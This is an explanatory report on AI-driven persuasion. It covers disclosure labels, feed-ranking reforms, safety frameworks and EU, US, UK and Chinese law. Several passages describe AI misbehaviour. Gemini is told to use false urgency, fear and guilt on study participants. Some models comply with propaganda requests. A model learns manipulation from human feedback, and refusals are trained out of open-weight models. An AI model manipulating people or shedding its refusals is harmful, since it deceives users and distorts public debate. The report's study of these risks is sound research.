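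The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. People noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. However, it described the model as an expert trained in US policy, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. A plainer label on a less reliable message might have more effect.

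Some earlier experiments seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message do not necessarily match how much it persuades them, so both results could be right.

Labels have more effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that a realistic picture serves as evidence that something happened, and the label takes that evidence away. The strength of a written argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

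A label can also mislead, because it doesn't indicate whether the content is accurate. The Debrief reports on research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### Disclosing the intent to persuade

In conversations, it matters more whether people know the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in a July 2026 experiment that randomly divided participants into three groups, all of which talked with the same chatbot. The first group saw no notice. The second saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a banner that stayed on screen. The third was also told which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to change their opinion without saying so, which they could read word for word.

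| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label alone. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking with a chatbot. Disclosing the intent made people argue back more in their heads and rate the conversation as more manipulative. They did not leave the conversation sooner, although they had to complete at least two rounds. Because the notice disclosed the goal, the method and the secrecy together, the experiment can't show which of these put people on guard.

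### Who would disclose honestly

A covert operation won't disclose its use of machine-made persuasion, and even a legitimate campaign has reasons not to. The participants who learned of the chatbot's intent found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about contact from a campaign. People judged it more harshly when its stated aim was to persuade rather than inform them, and when they would be talking to a chatbot. A campaign that discloses its persuasive aim and its use of a chatbot is therefore at a disadvantage against one that hides them.

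Voluntary disclosure seems to be uncommon. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. They found that AI-generated content had increased and campaigns frequently did not disclose it. These findings rely on detectors, which make the errors described above.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a statement of intent can be misleading because it depends on what the operator reports. They want such statements to be binding and open to audit. An AI company that supplies a campaign's chatbot could compare the statement with the instructions the campaign gave the model. Nobody could easily do this if the model ran on the campaign's own computers.

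A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because a school, a platform or a public broadcaster can give it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Participants then talked with GPT-4.1 about housing or with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions.

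Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%, but the average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference. The warning did not detectably lower people's trust in AI in general.

People read the warning just before a single conversation, so its effect could fade with time or repetition. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning could also make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a false belief. A warning about chatbots also gives little protection to someone who thinks they are talking with a person, as the Reddit users did.

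## Changing what feeds and models are trained to do

Platforms and AI companies can change what their systems are trained to do, so that a feed stops rewarding quarrels or a model stops writing propaganda. A warning protects one reader from one chatbot but doesn't change how the chatbot behaves.

### Ranking by what users say they want

No platform can ask every user about every post. According to *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), platforms usually survey a small share of users about a few posts, then use a model to predict how other people would answer about similar posts. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether a post is good for the world.

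The predicted answer can simply become another term in the feed's weighted sum. With X's weights of August 2026, post A in the earlier example scored 0.075 and post B scored 0.165, because B was more likely to draw replies. Suppose the model puts the chance that the user would ask for more posts like A at 70%, and for more like B at 30%. If the platform gives this answer a weight of 0.5, the scores become

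A: 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.425

B: 0.165 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.315,

and A moves ahead. Platforms still rely mostly on engagement, because it is much cheaper to collect than survey answers.

Ranking by stated preferences also has a political drawback. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, sorting tweets by what users said they wanted made feeds less hostile, but largely by removing tweets from political opponents.

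### Ranking for approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking avoids this by favouring posts that please people who usually disagree. Suppose 70% of a platform's users lean left and 30% lean right. Post C mocks a right-wing politician, and 80% of the left and 10% of the right approve of it. Post D explains how a town shortened its hospital waiting lists, and 45% of the left and 40% of the right approve. Average approval among all users is

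C: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59

D: 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.435,

so a feed that ranks by average approval puts C first. A simple bridging score multiplies the two groups' approval rates instead:

C: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

D: 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18.

Now D comes first, because enthusiasm on one side can't make up for rejection on the other.

Platforms have rarely used bridging to rank whole feeds. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, where X and some other platforms use it to choose which user-written notes to display under a post. Approval from both sides also doesn't guarantee that a post is accurate or important. Bridging would rank a picture of a kitten far above a correct report that embarrasses one party.

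### A six-month test of five rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. The extension changed some participants' feeds for up to six months and left a control group with the platforms' own rankings. The table shows the effect on an index of affective polarisation.

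| What the ranking did | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion or reasoning | Not detectable |
| Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties | Not detectable |
| Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not detectable |
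| Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they rated their own party lower. In a much shorter experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of about 2 points. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between the parties or support for political violence.

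The evidence is less solid than one might expect from the number of participants. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and the average effect was significant at the 5% level, but the study had ten main outcomes. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the researchers compared each with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all of them together. The closest test of bridging, the ranking by expected approval from both sides, had no detectable effect of its own, though with about 1,400 people in each treatment group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

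The rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes per person per day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Only the results for X support the claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the full effect on use of a platform whose users are mostly on phones is unknown.

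Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarisation without detectably worsening users' experience.

### User controls and year-long comparison groups

A platform could let each user choose a ranking. Moehring and colleagues report that few people use the existing controls, which are often hard to find and seem to do little. For example, more than a fifth of Facebook advertisements have no topic set by the advertiser, so a user who blocks a topic may still see advertisements about it. They want every platform to offer at least one ranking designed for long-term value, meaning what users would want on reflection, and to make it the default for minors. They consider a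 chronological feed a poor alternative because it rewards constant posting and users often switch back.

They also want platforms to keep a holdout group, a representative set of users who miss a year or more of design changes while everyone else receives them. Suppose an update raises average use from 30 to 31 minutes a day. A two-week test would count it as a success. But if 80% of the updated users are still active after a year, compared with 84% of the holdout group, average use among everyone who started is

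updated: 0.80 × 31 = 24.8 minutes

holdout: 0.84 × 30 = 25.2 minutes.

Platforms would also survey both groups about their experiences and publish the results, which independent auditors would check because a company could make its updates look better by letting the holdout group's feed get worse. Twitter kept a holdout group without personalised feeds for years, so such groups are practical.

However, comparing users who receive an update with a holdout group misses any harm that reaches both groups through other people's posts. The shorter experiments on feeds have the same limitation.

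### Testing a chatbot for manipulation

AI companies can test language models cheaply with benchmarks, which score a model's replies to fixed prompts or to another model playing the user. These tests show whether a model uses manipulative tactics, but not whether the tactics would work on a person. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured both in nine experiments, which covered public policy, investment and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 lived in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

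Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided imaginary money between two funds or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, without knowing that it had instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they told it not to deceive. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched.

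| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Another model counted the manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies that contained them, but it did not lead to more petition signatures or detectably increase the number of people who switched sides on policy. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works.

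That seems right, but it doesn't mean the tactics are useless. In the health task, the instruction to manipulate clearly raised the number of people who switched. In the investment task, it strengthened the preferences of more of the people who already leaned the model's way (49% compared with 42%). The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much more often the model used them in the other two tasks.

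Some tactics may make a message less persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on institutions or the media correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Results from one setting did not carry over well to another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini was least effective in the health task, perhaps because its safety training made its replies repetitive, or because the cards in that task were written as user reviews and were unusually persuasive. A company that had tested only health advice would have underestimated how much the model could influence investors.

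Simulated users are not a reliable substitute for real ones. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 30.3% of its replies to people. These percentages are rough, because the model that identified the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of difficult ones.

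### Refusals and training against propaganda

A safer model might refuse to write manipulative text. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked several models to write propaganda articles on given claims. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 complied, and a classifier labeled 99%, 77% and 99% of their articles, respectively, as propaganda. Companies have since replaced these models, but the results show that models from the same company can differ sharply, as GPT-4 refused requests that the later GPT-4o accepted. A standing instruction not to produce propaganda made no difference to GPT-4o.

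These requests were openly for propaganda, but real operators have little reason to reveal that purpose. Akbulut and colleagues mention another benchmark, PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their response. A model that passes such tests can still help an operator who presents the task as ordinary campaign writing or translation.

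Jose and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out of Llama 3.1. They prepared 1,000 pairs of articles, each with a propaganda version and a neutral version of the same claim, and used them in three training methods. The simplest trained the model only to imitate the neutral articles. Another trained it to prefer the neutral article in each pair. The third, ORPO, did both at once. The researchers then asked each trained model for propaganda on 250 new claims.

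| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles judged to be propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| Trained to prefer neutral articles | 28% | 5.3 |
| Trained to imitate neutral articles | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The techniques were name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving and exaggeration. Two people checked 50 of the ORPO model's articles and agreed that almost none were propaganda.

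The training clearly changed how the model writes, but nobody tested whether its articles persuade readers less. They may be no less persuasive, because the instruction that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments was to supply information rather than stir emotion. A calm article with one-sided facts would pass the classifier and could still serve a propagandist well. The researchers also tested the trained models with only one form of request, so different wording might still elicit propaganda.

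### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In 2025, OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune (2025) notes that the company had said it would not release a model rated above medium risk, so a high persuasion rating could have stopped a launch.

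In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company will address persuasion through its rules for how its models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

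Google added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it added the category because its early research pointed to manipulation as one of the areas where severe risks are most likely to arise. If tests suggest that a model is close to the critical level, the company has to analyse the risk and draw up a response. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls this level "exploratory".

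OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation among the key risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet new legal requirements. However, it says the Preparedness Framework, which dropped persuasion, is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The evidence partly supports both companies. Google's experiments show that persuasion can be measured, so it meets that part of OpenAI's test. Its severity is harder to judge, because hidden persuasion had little effect in ordinary use and most effects in experiments faded within months. Yet a shift that fades after a month could still decide a close election, and the election can't be rerun.

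Google's commitment is also weaker than its category suggests. In April 2026 it introduced a lower warning level for some risks, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation. It can release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In judging this, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk.

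### Why open-weight models escape these safeguards

Most safeguards on a commercial model work because the company runs it. OpenAI can filter requests to ChatGPT, watch for suspicious accounts and ban their owners. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer then can't see the requests, withdraw the copy or force its owner to install a safer version.

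Refusals trained into a model remain when its developer releases the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. The Russian network CopyCop apparently used versions of Llama 3 with their refusals removed. Jose and colleagues needed only one high-end graphics processor to train Llama 3.1 not to write propaganda. Their method teaches the model to favor preferred articles over rejected ones, so someone could presumably swap the two to train the propaganda back in. A propagandist could also use the original Llama 3.1, which lacks this training.

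Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. But its framework allows it to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

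## What the law forbids and requires

The law binds OpenAI and Google more firmly than their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite whenever they choose. The European Union has detailed rules on manipulation. Its AI Act bans the most harmful kinds and requires labels on much machine-made content, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms design and rank their feeds. The United States has no comparable federal law, so most of the legal pressure on companies there comes from state laws and lawsuits.

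### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques which materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers left this wording unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026. They added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

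*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain each element. Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weak moments, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation earns better human feedback, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

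Distortion has to go beyond a minor influence. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can look at a particular person if the manipulation was personalised. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has changed, only that the system is likely to change it. Accurate statements can count too, because EU courts have held that a trader may mislead consumers by presenting true information in a distorting way.

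Significant harm is the hardest element to establish. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether it can be reversed. Short-lived effects count for less unless they happen often.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators need not show that the system impaired an informed decision. Loneliness is not on the list, so a regulator who wanted to act against a companion app that exploits lonely adults would have to use Article 5(1)(a).

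### A feed, a chatbot and a propaganda site

An addictive feed can use a manipulative technique even if its engineers only wanted longer sessions. However, the European Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. Harm to adults would also be difficult to prove, since experiments have not shown that ranked feeds make the average adult unhappy. A product for children is more likely to break the law. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful addictive designs.

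A covertly slanted chatbot, like the one that argued about universal basic income, probably meets the first condition. The Commission's account of lawful persuasion includes explaining the system's objectives, and a hidden instruction conceals them. The second condition is doubtful, because that chatbot hardly changed its users' opinions, which looks like the minor influence that the ban excludes. A regulator could rely on the operator's aim instead, because the article covers systems with the objective of distorting behaviour as well as those that actually distort it.

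The case would most likely fail to show harm, because a changed opinion about an economic policy is not an injury, an illness or a financial loss. The guidelines mention harm to society, but mainly as something that can add to individual harm. The case would be stronger against a chatbot that pushed people toward violence or ruinous investments. The European Commission has also considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, and found that they did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban.

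A foreign propaganda site that has a language model write fabricated news, as the CopyCop network did, clearly uses a deceptive technique. Articles that incite violence against a minority could cause the harm that the EU AI Act's ban requires, whereas a false story about a president's finances mostly damages public debate. The Act covers foreign businesses whose AI output is used in the EU, but even a clear breach would be hard to punish because a fine would have little effect on an anonymous operator in Russia.

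The developer of the model is easier to reach. The European Commission expects developers to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt them from Article 5 of the AI Act. But the Act doesn't cover propaganda that people write or copy without AI. The EU has instead imposed sanctions on some outlets, which apply whether or not AI wrote the articles.

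Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but according to the Commission's 2026 report, the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) instead gives August 2025 as the date the ban became enforceable. It found no announced enforcement action a year after the ban began.

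### Labels on machine-made content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure whether or not the content is harmful. It places some duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and others on deployers, who use them professionally.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tell people they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider | Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
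| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer | Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 amendments set the later date for systems already on the market before 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) says the delay was meant to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. That grace period has now ended, so all four duties are in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

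The duty to disclose that text is AI-generated has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 require a substantive review rather than a cursory check, and that any significant change by AI after the review cancels the exception. Even so, a party could have a language model write an article, have an employee edit it properly and publish it without a label. The articles that Iran's invented journalists placed with real outlets might also have qualified, since editors had accepted responsibility for them.

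Providers don't have to mark output if their system only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. Article 50 does cover open-source systems, but their users can easily leave out the mark.

Article 50 also doesn't require a chatbot to disclose its goal, although in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment disclosing the goal reduced persuasion and the AI label did not.

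A voluntary code gives companies practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June 2026. Under the code, providers should generally combine several layers of machine-readable marking. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, around half of them small or recently founded companies. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part for providers.

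According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. That makes enforcement more predictable for them. But the amending regulation states that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so a regulator could still find that a company following the code had broken Article 50.

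### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The DSA covers online platforms whether or not they use AI. Article 25 bans interfaces, often called dark patterns, that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. Article 25 is harder to apply to a feed that shows people what holds their attention than to a misleading badge.

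Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They have to say which criteria matter most and why, but they don't have to publish the weights, though X did so voluntarily. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts would normally qualify as a version without profiling.

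The option of a feed without profiling does little if the app keeps switching back to the profiled one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and to keep that choice when they reopen the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design and algorithms, including risks to minors, mental health and elections (Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA). This duty has a lower threshold than the AI Act's ban, because regulators can act on a poor risk assessment without proving that the platform manipulated anyone. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, the Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms. The Council of the European Union describes the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the first step in examining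 those systems.

The Commission has used the systemic-risk duty against addictive design. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, in May of that year. In February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the DSA. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. The company can respond to them or offer changes before the Commission decides on any fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The proceedings against Meta similarly concern compulsive use and feeds that draw children into ever more of the same material.

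The EU has separate rules for political advertising, which have applied since October 2025. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. They must also disclose their targeting methods, including any use of AI. In response, Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU.

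### US laws on feeds and companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws in 2024 restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. Both laws define these broadly as feeds that select posts using data about the user, and both require a parent's consent before a platform shows one to someone under 18. California's law initially applies only when a platform knows that a user is a minor, but from 1 January 2027 platforms must take steps to determine users' ages. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

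NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's act under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the act but blocked a rule on hiding like counts from minors. The court found that whether the First Amendment protects a personalised feed depends on how that feed works, which NetChoice could not establish for all its members at once.

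The Supreme Court had left the same question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. X's ranking formula is close to such a feed, although the company also chooses the weights and filters some posts.

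California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar reminders and suicide procedures since November 2025. Neither law specifically bans the pleading replies that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps give when users say goodbye.

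Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a suit against Character.ai over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled before the court made a final decision on the question.

### Juries, attorneys general and closed federal offices

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. People who say that social media harmed them have therefore sued over design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. It was a test case for thousands of similar claims, but the verdict does not bind other juries. The same month,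 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the apps' design had harmed one person, while the experiments on feeds measure average effects on thousands of people. The verdict is therefore consistent with a small average effect, and it provides little evidence about the average user.

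OpenAI now faces similar suits over its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Courts have yet to test the allegations.

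The federal government has withdrawn from much of its work against foreign influence operations. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda abroad. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The public therefore depends more on AI companies' own reports about these operations.

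### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI widely in the November 2026 elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by Poynter and puts the spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed about 90% of the ads.

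*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue.

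More than half of the states have laws on deceptive AI in election messages, but a campaign that runs an AI-generated ad without a label doesn't necessarily break them. These laws typically cover realistic fakes of a candidate in the weeks or months before a vote, and many require a disclaimer rather than banning the ad. They usually wouldn't cover an AI-generated picture of an empty factory. To measure compliance, researchers would have to count only the ads that a state's law covers.

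In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. The judge found that the law restricting deceptive election material violated the First Amendment, and that the law requiring large platforms to remove or label such material conflicted with Section 230.

### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including disinformation that amounts to the crime of foreign interference. Since July 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have also had to keep harmful material out of their recommendations to children. The law focuses more on what feeds show than on how long they keep people watching.

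China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not design algorithms that induce addiction. These rules resemble the EU's in places, but they also require algorithms to promote "mainstream values", which gives the state direct influence over the opinions people see. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden markings on AI-generated content.

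### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws fear that governments will use the power to stop manipulation to control political argument. Someone has to decide which messages mislead, and a government has a stake in that decision. The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee made this case against the DSA in its July 2025 report *The Foreign Censorship Threat*. The Trump administration also accused some of the federal offices it closed of helping to censor Americans.

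Supporters reply that a law can restrict design and deception without favouring any opinion. A ban on sending notifications to children at night applies equally to every post. A rule against posing as a rape victim or a local journalist applies whichever side the impostor supports. The EU's ban on manipulation likewise depends on the technique and the harm, not the message.

The reply is convincing for rules like these, but less so for rules on ranking. A feed is also a selection of speech, so a law that restricts how a platform orders posts changes which opinions people see. If a government required platforms to move hostile posts down, as Piccardi and colleagues did in their experiment, someone would have to judge what each post said, and the government would be regulating content. A rule that platforms must offer a feed without profiling avoids this problem because users choose the feed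 and nobody has to judge the posts.

The DSA's duty to reduce risks to elections is harder to defend as neutral. A regulator can stay politically neutral when it checks whether a platform removes fake accounts, but to judge whether a feed shows too much divisive material, it has to decide what counts as divisive. Requiring platforms to publish the results of long-term holdout tests would give the public evidence about a feed's effects without telling the company which posts to show.
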